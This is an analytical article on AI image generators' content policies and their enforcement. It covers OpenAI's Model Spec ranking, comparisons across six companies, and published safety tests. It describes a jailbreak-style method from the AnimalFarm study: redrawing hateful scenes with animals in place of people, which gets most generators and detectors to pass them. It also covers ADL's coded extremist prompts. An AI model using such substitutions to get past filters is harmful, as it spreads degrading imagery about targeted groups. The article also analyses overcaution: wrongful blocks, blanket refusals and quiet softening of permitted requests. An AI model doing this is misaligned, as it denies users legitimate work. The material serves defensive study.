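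## What AI companies' written rules forbid

European law does not require a company to refuse a request for a degrading picture of marchers, and American law lets the company choose. In most cases, then, companies decide what their generators refuse. They publish these decisions in two forms. A usage policy lists what customers promise not to do with the product, and a behaviour document describes what the model itself should produce. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that many developers link the two through training. People rate a model's answers, and the company uses the ratings to make the model less likely to give answers that break its policy.

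OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and its image generator, publishes unusually detailed rules of both kinds, so they show most clearly what a company allows and forbids.

### How OpenAI ranks its rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version dated 27 October 2025, describes how the company wants its models to behave. Every rule in it has one of five levels of authority:

- Root rules bind everyone, and no instruction in a conversation can change them.
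- System rules can vary between products or with a user's age, but only OpenAI can change them.
- Developer rules give way to instructions from customers who build their own applications on OpenAI's models.
- User rules give way to an explicit instruction from the person typing.
- Guidelines give way even to a hint. Someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

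A rule's effect depends on its level as much as its wording. Developers and users cannot override a root-level ban, but the same words at user level only set a default, which applies unless someone asks for something else.

OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) why it keeps its fixed rules few. It expects people to use AI as widely as they use the internet, so it wants to limit intellectual freedom only where it thinks a rule is necessary for almost everyone. It adds that a model rarely has full information about a user's situation or intent, or about what will happen to the output later, and that specific rules partly make up for this. Image generators have the same problem, since OpenAI does not know what caption a customer will put on a picture.

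The *Model Spec* applies to images because, in ChatGPT, a chat model receives the request first and can decline to start the image generator. OpenAI then applies other checks based on more detailed policies.

### Hateful pictures and merely insulting ones

OpenAI's root-level rule against hateful content forbids its models to generate such content targeting protected groups, and gives race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability as examples. The ban covers slurs, insults and any language that "demeans or dehumanizes". It would cover the video of the Obamas as apes whatever the caption, and a snake in a skullcap if the model recognised that the skullcap stood for Muslims. But the clause refers to "language" and all its examples are written requests, so a model trained on such examples could miss who is being attacked, as Meta's moderators did with the Croatian cartoon that showed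 Serbs as rats without using the word "Serb".

OpenAI's exception covers material that discusses hatred critically, analytically or educationally without endorsing it. In one example, a user asks for a piece of extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites and an explanation of why it is harmful. The model may quote a 1930s antisemitic leaflet if it labels and explains the quotation, but it may not print the same words as a bare historical slogan. The exception does not mention art, satire or fiction. A novelist who wanted a racist poster for a fictional tavern wall would have to argue that the book criticizes it.

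A separate clause on abuse of individuals is only a user-level default. The model should not engage in "gratuitous abuse, harassment, or negativity toward individuals" unless a user explicitly instructs it to and no other rule forbids it. In the example, a short, balding computer science professor asks for a roast and gets one. OpenAI later used the same case to explain how it ranks instructions, since a request to be roasted generally outranks the policy against abuse.

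The example is easy because the professor is mocking himself. But the exception, as worded, does not require the user to be the target. Someone who requests an image of Mike Johnson with excrement falling on his head has explicitly instructed the model to insult an individual. On its face, the clause prevents unprompted insults but does little to stop the model from drawing them on request.

Two of OpenAI's examples show how much depends on the list of traits. In each, a user wants a classified ad for a "fun and active" roommate in Brooklyn. One user adds "No white people", and the model should write the ad without the exclusion. The other adds "No parents", and the model should write the ad as requested, because refusing would be a mistake. Parents are a large and recognisable group, but they are not on the list. OpenAI gives no example about political opinion, but following this pattern,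 the model would presumably also write an ad that said "No Republicans" or "No socialists".

The rules protect "No Kings" marchers less than they protect Johnson or the parents. The hate clause concerns protected groups and the abuse clause concerns individuals, so neither covers a crowd that shares only an opinion. OpenAI could read "etc." to include politics, but discrimination laws commonly cover all the traits it names, and adding another would be a guess.

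### Gore, extremism and political persuasion

OpenAI also restricts what images show, whoever the target is. Under its system-level rules, its models should not produce extreme gore, including in visual content, except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other suitable contexts. Hateful content has no such exception for art, so a painter can ask for a battlefield of mangled bodies but cannot cite art alone to obtain a caricature that shows a religious minority as vermin.

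The rule doesn't cover violence short of extreme gore, such as police spraying protesters in the face with mace or a crowd punching an immigration agent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a safety report on the image generator that the company added to ChatGPT in March 2025, is more specific about pictures. OpenAI generally allows violence in artistic, creative or fictional contexts and tries to prevent "photorealistic, graphically violent imagery in certain contexts", but the report doesn't specify which contexts. This rule is likely to stop only pictures that are both lifelike and graphic, so a cartoon massacre of marchers would probably pass, as would a lifelike picture of a bloodless beating.

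OpenAI's root-level rule on extremism depends on the cause that an image promotes. The company's models must not praise, endorse or aid "extremist agendas that promote violence". They should refuse to write a recruitment pamphlet for Islamic State even with a disclaimer, though they may discuss the group factually. A poster glorifying a neo-Nazi gang beating marchers would break this rule, but one glorifying unnamed police officers for the same beating would not, because a police force is not an extremist movement.

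Another OpenAI root rule forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, but allows persuasive political content for a broad audience. For example, its models should refuse to write posts that stir up anti-government feeling among Britons aged 18 to 25 by playing on their money worries. The rule would not cover the "King Trump" clip, which was for a broad audience, but it could cover a version made to scare young Latino citizens out of attending rallies.

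These clauses date from October 2025, and OpenAI has since revised the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the revision of 18 August 2026 clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, removed guidance written for older models, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The notes list no change to the rules on hate, abuse, gore or extremism, but they mention a few other small changes without describing them, so the wording of those clauses may differ slightly.

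### What is left for protesters

The hate clause does not list political groups, so protesters have to rely on the promises that customers make for protection. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026, replacing *Usage policies* (2025), which had been in force since 29 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies*, the changes concern training rival models, children and teenagers, high-stakes decisions, national security and companies that resell access. The bans that matter for protesters read the same as in the 2025 version. Customers may not use the services for "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation", or for "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence".

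None of these bans depends on a list of protected traits, so they also cover marchers, immigration agents and other groups defined by a job or an opinion. For example, a user who asked for a picture of gunmen firing on next Saturday's march, with the time and place, would break the ban on threats regardless of which side was marching.

The bans on threats and violence apply less clearly to images that only celebrate violence, since someone who asks ChatGPT for a cartoon of a beating isn't using it to hurt anyone. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes taking action, including cutting off access, when the company detects someone trying to plan or carry out violence with its tools. The rule clearly covers those cases, but whether it also covers a drawing that celebrates violence depends on how broadly OpenAI interprets it. The short policy text gives no examples.

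An older OpenAI page, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), fills part of the gap. The page, last updated in July 2025, barred content that "promotes or causes harm", including content made to harass people or promote violence. Its examples of harassment are targeted harassment and bullying, which suggest an identifiable victim. OpenAI had stricter rules for the public feed of Sora, its video generator, where it said it would remove realistic graphic violence and content glorifying hatred. A user could therefore make some clips that OpenAI would remove from the feed, and could still post them elsewhere.

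If Xerias, the pseudonymous maker of the "King Trump" video, had used OpenAI's tools under these rules, the hate rule would not have applied. The default against abuse protects individuals, and a user can override it with an explicit request. The rules on gore and extremism would not have applied either, because the video shows sludge rather than gore, and mocking protesters is not in itself an extremist agenda. The likeness policy forbids using someone's image without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", and viewers would not mistake a crowned president dropping sludge from a plane for real footage.

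The clip would still have broken a rule because it showed the influencer Harry Sisson. The July 2025 page barred users from editing images or videos of a real person without that person's explicit consent, and from making images that harass or otherwise harm the person depicted. Xerias had taken Sisson's own footage and edited it to show sludge falling on him. If the clip had shown another synthetic marcher instead, the clearest ground for refusing it would have disappeared, although it would have insulted the several million people it was about just as much.

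The marchers could cite two vaguer passages. OpenAI's usage policy bars using its services to interfere with people's exercise of human rights, which include peaceful assembly, or for "demobilization activities". In elections, that term usually means discouraging people from voting. An image meant to frighten people away from a march comes close to this, but a joke about people who have already gone home does not. The *Model Spec* also opens with a commitment not to let OpenAI's models be used for "eroding participation in civic processes". But OpenAI says these opening pages are not direct instructions to the model and help only where the rules themselves are ambiguous.

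OpenAI also uses internal categories that it does not publish in full. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports tests of the filters on a newer image generator under headings that include hate, violence, extremism, abuse and "political". The card doesn't define the political heading, but it warns about convincing deepfakes, including political ones. Another category covers religious figures, religious satire and "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people", all of which OpenAI describes as things to protect against. Religious satire is surprising here, since nothing in the public *Model Spec* bars a joke about a doctrine. OpenAI may mean only satire that attacks believers, but the card gives no such limit.

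All of these results also hold for a conservative rally, an anti-immigration march or a crowd of immigration agents. OpenAI's written rules treat political sides evenly by protecting none of them as a group.

### From blanket refusals to "real-world harm"

OpenAI used to refuse far more, and tried to block every picture of a public figure in its DALL·E generators. It dropped that approach when it put the new generator into ChatGPT in March 2025. That week, in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang (2025), who led the company's work on model behaviour, described a shift away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" and towards narrower rules that target real-world harm.

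Jang mainly argues that employees of an AI laboratory should not judge what other people may create, partly because users keep finding good uses that the staff never imagined. Staff would ask whether the world needed better meme-making when people could use the same memes to hurt others. Jang came to think this question was unfair because it required people to justify small everyday pleasures against a hypothetical worst case, while nobody counted the jokes and ideas that a refusal prevents.

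OpenAI did not want to judge which public figures were important enough for special treatment, so it created an opt-out list for anyone its models can depict. According to the system card, the rules on violence and hateful imagery still apply to pictures of public figures, and OpenAI hoped to allow uses such as satire and political speech. Johnson could therefore have asked to be kept out of OpenAI's pictures, including any involving excrement. The list does not protect the "No Kings" movement, because no one can opt out on its behalf and a marcher whom the generator cannot draw by name has nothing to remove.

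Under the policy on offence, OpenAI's staff consider whether their discomfort comes from their own tastes or from a risk of real harm. Jang gives two examples of requests that the earlier model used to refuse, one to make a person's eyes look more Asian and another to make a person heavier. By refusing, OpenAI unintentionally implied that being Asian or heavy is offensive. That is a good argument against filters that react to a mere mention of race. It is weaker against a rule on degradation, since few people think that objecting to an image of marchers covered in sewage implies prejudice against the marchers.

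Jang's third case is the swastika. A total ban would have removed it from history lessons and from cultures where it has another meaning, so OpenAI decided to allow it and work on technical ways to recognise misuse. The system card permits such symbols in critical, educational or "otherwise neutral" settings, as long as the picture does not clearly praise or endorse an extremist cause. This is looser than the *Model Spec*, which requires a critical, analytical or educational purpose for hateful content about protected groups. A plain swastika on a white background might be allowed under the system card but not under the *Model Spec*.

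OpenAI's rule on visual style concerned artists' interests and did not address the use of a soft cartoon look for violent scenes. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reported that the company refused requests to imitate a living artist by name but allowed the style of a whole studio. Pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli spread widely online in the same month that the Indian collection of anti-Muslim images peaked.

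Jang does not define real-world harm. If it means violence, the psychological evidence supports refusing the Obama video more strongly than refusing the sludge clip, and OpenAI's hate rule already makes roughly this distinction. If it also includes humiliation or fear of going to the next march, the marchers have a claim that the published rules hardly address. Jang says that OpenAI expected to revise its policies as it learned from use, and that some people would see fewer restrictions as a lowering of its standards.

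### Google's broad bans and broad exceptions

Google takes the opposite approach, with broad prohibitions that it may waive. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bars customers from generating or distributing content that facilitates hatred or hate speech, violence or the incitement of violence, or "harassment, bullying, intimidation, abuse, or the insulting of others". The ban on insults is not limited to severe ones or to those that target particular traits. Taken literally, it covers the "King Trump" clip, Jared Moskowitz's reply to it, and most political cartoons.

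Under Google's *Policy guidelines* for its Gemini app, Gemini should not depict "sensational, shocking, or gratuitous violence, whether real or fictional", such as excessive blood, gore or injuries. Google applies the same limit to fiction and fact, whereas OpenAI generally allows violence in fiction. Google's limit concerns gratuitous violence, so it is unclear whether a bloodless clip of police macing a protester exceeds it. An earlier edition, *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, has the same sentence on violence.

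The guidelines also bar output that incites violence, makes malicious attacks, or bullies or threatens individuals or groups. Google gives malicious comparisons of protected groups to animals as an example of what Gemini should not produce. That example is closer than anything in OpenAI's text to the psychologists' idea of animalistic dehumanization, and it would directly cover an image of a snake in a skullcap. The general ban on malicious attacks could cover marchers, but the animal example applies only to protected groups.

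The exceptions are just as wide. When Google simplified its use policy, it added that it may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms. 9to5Google noted that Google was no more specific than that. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes the new exceptions as covering certain educational, artistic, journalistic or academic uses and says that the company is not changing how it enforces its rules. The Gemini guidelines also say that "context matters", as Tom's Guide's *Gemini gets new rules of behavior* reported.

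A user cannot predict from these texts whether Gemini will draw a politician as a pig. The ban on insults suggests that it will refuse, the artistic exception suggests that it will comply, and Google decides which applies using internal guidance that outsiders have not seen. OpenAI's ranking also has gaps, but a reader can usually work out what it implies.

### Meta's leaked standards

In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's AI products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, which ran to more than 200 pages. Its examples of acceptable outputs showed the limit of what Meta would tolerate, and according to the document they were not necessarily ideal or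 even preferable.

Reuters described several pairs of violent pictures:

- For the request "kids fighting", Meta AI could show a boy punching a girl in the face, but not a realistic image of one small girl impaling another.
- For "man disemboweling a woman", it could show a man threatening a woman with a chainsaw, but not attacking her with it.
- For "hurting an old man", it could produce images that stopped short of death or gore. The standards expressly accepted pictures of adults, even elderly ones, being punched or kicked.

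In all three, Meta drew the line according to how severe the injury was. The examples do not depend on who the victim is, why the attacker strikes or whether the picture encourages viewers to enjoy the violence. By that standard, clips of mobs beating immigration agents and clips of police beating protesters would be acceptable as long as the injuries were not severe. Four months earlier, Meta's Oversight Board had reasoned quite differently about the image of the giant chasing Muslim men, which showed no injury.

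The leaked standards prohibited hate speech but allowed Meta AI to create statements that demean people on the basis of protected characteristics. Reuters' example was a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Evelyn Douek, who studies speech regulation at Stanford Law School, was puzzled that Meta would accept this, and distinguished between a company letting a user post such material and producing it itself. Her distinction matters more for pictures, which a user could not easily have made alone.

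Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company was revising it and had removed passages that let chatbots hold romantic conversations with children. He called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies. Meta did not comment on the passages about violent pictures and race. Stone said the company had not revised the other passages Reuters had raised, and Meta declined to share the new version.

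### Six companies compared

The remaining three companies published shorter rules. Midjourney, one of the first popular image generators, banned images that are "inherently disrespectful, aggressive, hateful, or otherwise abusive" in its community guidelines. It has also listed pictures of shooting or bombing someone as examples of banned gore, and barred inflammatory images of public figures and use of its service for political campaigns. As written, these are the strictest rules of the six companies, and also the vaguest, since almost any caricature is disrespectful.

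xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, took nearly the opposite course. Its acceptable use policy of early 2025 told users to obey the law, not to promote critical harm to human life and not to depict real people pornographically. It had no separate clause on hateful or demeaning pictures.

Anthropic's Claude works mainly with text, but the company's usage policy covers whatever customers make with it. The 2025 version barred graphic violence, gratuitous gore, and promoting discrimination based on listed protected attributes or other identifying traits. It also forbade content that humiliates individuals or celebrates their suffering. That prohibition describes the harm in the "King Trump" clip better than anything in the other companies' rules, although, like OpenAI's abuse clause, it refers to individuals rather than groups.

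Companies revise these texts often. The table gives OpenAI's and Google's published rules, Meta's leaked standards, and the 2025 rules of the other three.

| Company | Protected groups | Political groups | Non-graphic violence | Degradation | Exceptions for art or satire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Root-level ban on hateful content | Not listed; general bans on threats, harassment and violence apply | Generally allowed in artistic or fictional images | Banned for protected groups; for individuals, a default that users can change, plus a ban on harassment | Art exception for gore; none for hate |
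| Google | Ban on hate speech, including malicious animal comparisons | Not listed; bans on insults and malicious attacks apply to anyone | Banned if sensational, shocking or gratuitous, even in fiction | Ban on "insulting" others | Google may make exceptions for art; it does not name satire |
| Meta (leaked standards) | Ban on hate speech, but demeaning statements allowed | None reported | Allowed, including punches and kicks | No general ban reported | None reported |
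| xAI | No separate clause | No separate clause | Allowed unless it promotes critical harm to life | No general ban; pornographic images of real people banned | None spelled out |
| Midjourney | Ban on hateful images | Not listed; ban on disrespectful images applies to anyone | Shooting and bombing treated as gore | Banned if disrespectful or abusive | None spelled out |
| Anthropic | Ban on promoting discrimination | Not listed, though the list of traits is open-ended | Only graphic violence expressly banned | Ban on humiliating individuals or celebrating their suffering | None spelled out |

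None of the six companies' rules name political groups as such. Marchers get the most protection from the written rules of Google and Midjourney, which forbid insulting anyone. Those rules also protect presidents and congressmen from their own citizens' mockery, so a company that enforced them literally would have to refuse Moskowitz's video and the Colombian cartoon of police beating a man on the ground. OpenAI's and xAI's rules leave room for both, and for the sludge imagery as well.

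Satire is almost absent from the rules. OpenAI mentions it as a benefit of allowing public figures and, in a later document, as a category to guard against when the subject is religion. Google lists art among its exceptions, but not jokes. Yet officials and politicians defended the excrement videos and the sombreros as satire and joking.

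## How the rules are enforced and how often they fail

Software has to do most of the enforcement because people now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), too many for staff to review. The software runs a series of automatic checks, called a filter chain, on the request, any picture the user uploads and the finished image. It can fail by letting a forbidden image through (a wrongful pass) or by refusing a permitted one (a wrongful block). OpenAI publishes figures for wrongful passes but not for wrongful blocks.

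### One request through the chain

The system card, or safety report, for ChatGPT Images 2.5, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the clearest public description of a filter chain. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of an acquaintance at a march and asks ChatGPT to edit it so that sewage rains on them and the crowd.

OpenAI has a language model check requests against company policy before they reach the image generator. If the model judges that a request breaks policy, ChatGPT refuses it. The model can't find out whether an acquaintance agreed to be joked about, though OpenAI's July 2025 rule on editing pictures of real people depended on that consent.

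If the request passes, another model, trained to interpret both text and pictures, examines everything the user supplied together, because an edit can be malicious even when the photograph is harmless. The footage of Harry Sisson used in the "King Trump" clip was an ordinary video of a man at a march, so there would have been no reason to block it based on the upload alone.

The generator then draws the picture, and the same safety model checks it before the user sees it. This last check can catch things that the request only hinted at. For example, the picture may make it obvious who the victims are, even if the user described them too vaguely for the earlier checks to identify them.

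An image that passes the checks carries a metadata label and an invisible watermark. These can help someone trace it back to ChatGPT, but they don't stop anyone from posting it.

OpenAI also monitors use after the fact. For biological weapons, its card describes review by people and automated systems, and suspension of accounts that show a pattern of misuse. It gives no comparable detail for hateful images, although this kind of review could reveal a user making hundreds of similar ones.

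OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) reports how many forbidden images each check caught in a test. OpenAI made 3,112 images from requests designed to break its rules. An automatic grader judged each image ten times and, by consensus, marked 685 as forbidden. The check on finished images caught 598 of these, or 87.3%. The check on the request caught 529, including 60 that the image check had missed. Together they caught 658, or 96.1%, leaving 27 that would have reached the user.

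The April card also reports tests of a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it draws and often turns a forbidden request into a permitted picture. Only 6.7% of its images were forbidden, against 22.0% in the standard mode, but the filters caught a smaller share of them than in standard mode, 87.5%. Perhaps the requests that still produced forbidden images were also the hardest for the filters to recognise. In both modes, a little under 1% of images were forbidden and missed by the filters.

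### OpenAI's results by category

For the September card, OpenAI again wrote requests meant to produce forbidden images and recorded whether each one produced a harmless image, no image, or a forbidden image. Images 2.5 comes in two versions, Flare, which is quick, and Sunburst, which is slower and more precise. The table gives the full results for Sunburst but only the failure rate for Flare.

| Category | Harmless picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown | Forbidden picture shown (Flare) |
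|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| All categories, including sexual content and self-harm | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% |

Of the five individual categories in the table, abuse has the highest failure rate for both versions. Some of these percentages probably represent very few pictures. The card doesn't give the number of requests in each category, but the abuse figures would fit a set of 118, with two failures for Sunburst and three for Flare, and the extremism figures would fit a set of 39. The older Images 2.0 let forbidden pictures through at a higher overall rate, 1.64%, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between it and either version.

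The failure rates also look lower because most requests never tested the filters. Nearly nine out of ten attempts to get a hateful image produced a harmless picture. Among requests that ended in a block or a forbidden picture, Sunburst let through 4.7% overall, 2.9% for hate and 6.2% for abuse. The 2.9% is the better guide to how well the filters work when the generator hasn't already turned a hateful request into a harmless picture.

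"Harmless" here means permitted by OpenAI's policies. A cartoon of sewage falling on synthetic marchers doesn't clearly break any of the published rules, so an automatic grader applying those rules would presumably count it as a success. The card therefore measures how well the chain follows OpenAI's rules, not harm that the rules leave out. These figures describe the September system. OpenAI replaced Images 2.5 with Images 2.6 in November 2026 and lists a separate system card for it on its *Deployment safety* page.

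### Animals in place of people

*AnimalFarm* (November 2026), the largest outside test of hateful images, found much worse results. It tested whether generators would draw a hateful scene with animals in place of the people. The researchers collected 792 images from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board and kept the 35 that two reviewers independently judged to show a hateful scene. They described each scene in words and asked eight generators to draw it with cats, rabbits, foxes, pigs or Labubu, a popular toy character. They also took 30 racist or antisemitic images from Wikimedia Commons, a public archive, and asked generators to replace the people with the same characters, either in a single edit or over two rounds of conversation.

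The test consisted of 14,250 queries, with every item run three times. The generators returned an image for 92.1% of the queries, and human reviewers labelled 95.9% of those images hateful. So 88.3% of all queries produced a hateful image.

GPT Image 2, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, did best. It produced hateful images for 66.6% of the text requests, while the other seven did so for 94% to 99%. Its rate was 68.0% for edits and 75.3% for conversations.

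Reviewers labelled every picture that GPT Image 2 returned for a text request as hateful. It returned nothing for a third of these requests, and some of those cases may have been technical failures rather than refusals. In OpenAI's own test, by contrast, a hateful request usually produced a harmless picture. GPT Image 2 returned images more often for requests in Chinese (77.3%) than in English (55.8%), while the other generators showed little difference between the languages.

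The 88.3% figure is based on only 65 source scenes, repeated with different characters, languages and generators. Reviewers also knew the original version of each scene, which had people in it. They agreed on 96% of the labels, but this slightly overstates their reliability, because nearly all the labels were "hateful" and even careless reviewers would often have agreed by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this, was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers mostly disagreed about ambiguous details such as colours or clothing, and rarely about pictures with an explicit prop such as a noose.

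### Tests of video tools

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, tested four video generators between August and October 2025. Its analysts wrote 50 requests involving antisemitic stories, extremist symbols and references to mass shooters, some overt and some in the coded language that extremists use. According to the ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*, OpenAI's Sora 2 refused 30 of them, Google's Veo 3 refused 10, a tool from the company Hedra refused 2, and OpenAI's older model, Sora 1, refused none.

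The gap between the two Sora models shows that a company can greatly improve its filters between versions. Sora 2 refused to depict a medieval blood-libel story that the other three tools depicted. But all four tools made videos that alluded to a conspiracy theory about Jews, and all four made cartoon-style or anime clips that referred to violent online networks or school shooters. A viewer who didn't know those subcultures would see nothing wrong with such a clip, and the filters presumably didn't detect a problem either. ADL wants companies to hire specialists who can keep up with extremist vocabulary.

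XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* tested two newer image generators on a public benchmark of unsafe requests. Google's Nano Banana Pro gave a safe result 52% of the time and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 40% of the time, and both did worst on violent and disturbing content. Google's model tended to quietly draw a milder version of what was requested, while Seedream either blocked the request or produced something highly toxic.

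### Why the figures are so far apart

OpenAI reports that Images 2.0 showed users a forbidden picture for 0.36% of hateful requests. *AnimalFarm* reports a figure of 66.6% for text requests to GPT Image 2, which is nearly the same product. Both figures could be correct, even though the second is about 185 times the first.

The biggest difference is in the requests. *AnimalFarm* aimed all its requests at a weak spot, the use of animals as stand-ins for people. OpenAI's set covers hate in general, and many of its requests may be the kind that the filters already recognise. A company can also fix the failures it knows about without fixing the underlying weakness. ADL says that the updated Sora refused several requests that ADL analysts had shared with OpenAI after earlier tests, so some of the 30 refusals may reflect fixes for those particular requests.

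Testers also define failure differently. ADL counted any hateful request a tool didn't refuse as a failure, even if the resulting video was harmless, while OpenAI counts a harmless picture as a success. Images 2.5 Sunburst blocked only 11.9% of hateful requests, so it would have failed on 88% of them by ADL's measure, compared with 40% for Sora 2. Some of Sora 2's 20 unrefused videos might have passed by OpenAI's measure, since ADL found that the outputs varied in how closely they followed the requests.

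The pictures then have to be labelled. OpenAI uses an automatic grader and acknowledges that its labels may be wrong. *AnimalFarm* used human reviewers who had seen the source scenes and worked from Anthropic's published definition of hate. The choice between human and AI graders could matter because an AI grader may miss the same images as the filters. If neither recognises a cartoon rabbit as hateful, the picture reaches the user and the test records it as harmless.

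The checks also depend on how a user reaches the model. *AnimalFarm* used GPT Image 2 through OpenAI's API, which lets programmers call a model from their own software. In ChatGPT, the chat model can decline or reword a request before it reaches the image model. The API has filters too. In *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user notes that a programmer whose finished image fails the last check gets an error message that identifies the output as the problem.

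OpenAI reported in April that 27 of 3,112 images from Images 2.0 (0.87%) were forbidden and undetected. Its September card lists a failure rate of 1.64%, nearly twice as high, for what is supposed to be the same system. The difference probably comes from a new set of requests or a new way of scoring them.

None of these numbers measures how often ordinary users get forbidden pictures, because OpenAI warns that its test requests are not typical, and the outside testers were trying to make the tools fail.

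The tests also largely leave out political groups. The targets in *AnimalFarm* are Asian, Black, Jewish and Muslim people, and ADL's requests dealt mainly with antisemitism, extremist groups and mass shooters. OpenAI has a "political" category but doesn't define it. So there is no published evidence on how often generators draw degrading pictures of left-wing marchers, right-wing marchers or immigration agents, or on whether they refuse one of these more readily than another. A researcher could test this fairly simply by keeping the scene and style constant, changing only the group, and comparing the refusals.

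### Teaching detectors to look past the animal

The check on finished images depends on a detector, a program that decides whether a picture is hateful. *AnimalFarm* tested five detectors on 4,370 of its hateful images. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, recognised 73.9% of them, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash with 67.7% and the other three with between 28% and 57%. About a tenth of the images got past all five detectors.

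These detectors do much better when the images show people rather than animals. GPT-5.5 caught all 30 of the original Wikimedia images, but 76.6% of the edited versions in which animals replaced the people. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 83% to 48.3%. Two commercial moderation services, one from OpenAI and one from Amazon, flagged none of the original 30, so the researchers left them out of the main test.

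To see why, the researchers compared matched pairs of pictures. One detector scored an anti-Asian caricature 0.73 for hatefulness and the same scene with a cat 0.34. It responded to the exaggerated face in the human version but responded less strongly in the cat version, although the mocking features were still there. The researchers chose these pairs as illustrations, so the pairs don't prove that every error has the same cause.

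The simplest remedy was to give detectors better instructions, including one to check whether the scene would be hateful if the animals were people. On a test set of 3,495 hateful and 3,650 innocent images, this raised Gemini's catch rate from 66.9% to 81.4% and GPT-5.5's from 76.1% to 79.3%.

Two remedies that were more complex did better. The researchers scored them by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the share of hateful images a detector catches with the share of images it flags that are hateful. GPT-5.5 without extra instructions scored 0.864.

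One of the remedies is called depiction reversal. One model describes the picture in words, another rewrites the description with humans in place of the animals, and a third judges whether the rewritten scene is hateful. The method scored 0.962, caught 92.7% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged three of the 3,650 innocent ones. Without the rewriting step, the catch rate fell to 69.2% and false alarms rose to about 170, an estimate based on the published scores.

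The other remedy was to train a small open model on 1,338 labelled images until it learned to make the same substitution in one pass. It scored 0.979 and caught 97.2%. It also caught 96.6% of the hateful Labubu images, although its training data included no Labubu images, so it had learned something more general than a list of animals.

Both remedies solve the problem *AnimalFarm* posed, in which an animal stands in for a person and the insult comes from the scene. They may not help when the animal itself is the insult. If software turned the apes in the Obama video back into people, it might describe two smiling people in a jungle and find nothing wrong. A snake in a skullcap would become a man in a skullcap. To catch those pictures too, a company would probably need to run one check that looks for the animal and another that looks past it.

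### Wrongful blocks

None of these tests measures how often filters refuse pictures they should allow. OpenAI's two cards cover only requests designed to break the rules, so a chain that refused every request would have had a failure rate of 0%.

*AnimalFarm* included harmless images, but they were easy to recognize as harmless. Claude wrote 100 scenarios of everyday, positive or neutral content, and image generators made most of the pictures from them. The researchers collected a few hundred more from a web search. Three false alarms among such pictures is a good result, but a detector that accepts a picture of a cat in a kitchen might reject a newspaper cartoon of a minister as a pig, a news illustration of police beating a marcher, or a poster for a school lesson on Nazi propaganda.

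In one anecdote from the developer forum thread, a user asked for a mythical creature, part human and part snake. The request passed the early checks and the generator drew the picture, but the final check withheld it because it might break the rules on nudity. ChatGPT doesn't show blocked images, so the user couldn't tell whether the filter was wrong. Another user suggested that ChatGPT should propose an acceptable alternative when it blocks an image. This is a single case about nudity, so it proves little about satire, but it shows why wrongful blocks are hard to count from outside, since the only person who notices one can't see the image.

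Some wrongful blocks on social networks are well documented, such as Meta's removal of a Colombian cartoon of police beating a man. OpenAI has conceded that an earlier image generator refused innocent requests to change a person's features. These examples don't show how often wrongful blocks happen.

Education may be the hardest exception to protect. The 30 images that *AnimalFarm* edited came from Wikimedia Commons, which keeps old racist caricatures as historical documents. GPT-5.5 flagged all 30 as hateful, which they are by an ordinary definition. But OpenAI's written exception for educational use is meant to allow a history teacher to upload one of them and enlarge it for a slide. A filter that checks only the image can't distinguish the teacher from a propagandist, and one that also checks the request has to determine whether the teacher's stated purpose is true. ADL's analysts and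 the *AnimalFarm* researchers also had good reasons for wanting hateful images.

Another error that nobody counts is quietly softening a legitimate picture. Answering a hateful request with a harmless picture is a good result, but a satirist whose request is handled the same way gets a weaker cartoon and may assume the tool couldn't do better. This is a milder error than an outright block, but it is harder to notice because there is no refusal to complain about. OpenAI's thinking mode and Google's Nano Banana Pro both work partly by softening pictures.

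### Rare violations among billions of images

Wrongful blocks matter because forbidden requests are probably rare, so even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can block far more acceptable requests than forbidden ones.

In September 2026 people were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Treat that as 3 billion requests, and suppose that 1 in 10,000 is forbidden. That gives 300,000 forbidden requests. Suppose also that the filters catch 98% of them and wrongly block 0.5% of the rest. Then each week:

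- the filters correctly block 294,000 requests;
- 6,000 forbidden pictures get through;
- the filters wrongly block about 15 million permitted requests.

There are 51 wrongful blocks for every correct one, so about 98% of blocked requests are for something permitted. At November's 4 billion images a week, the counts rise by a third and the proportions stay the same.

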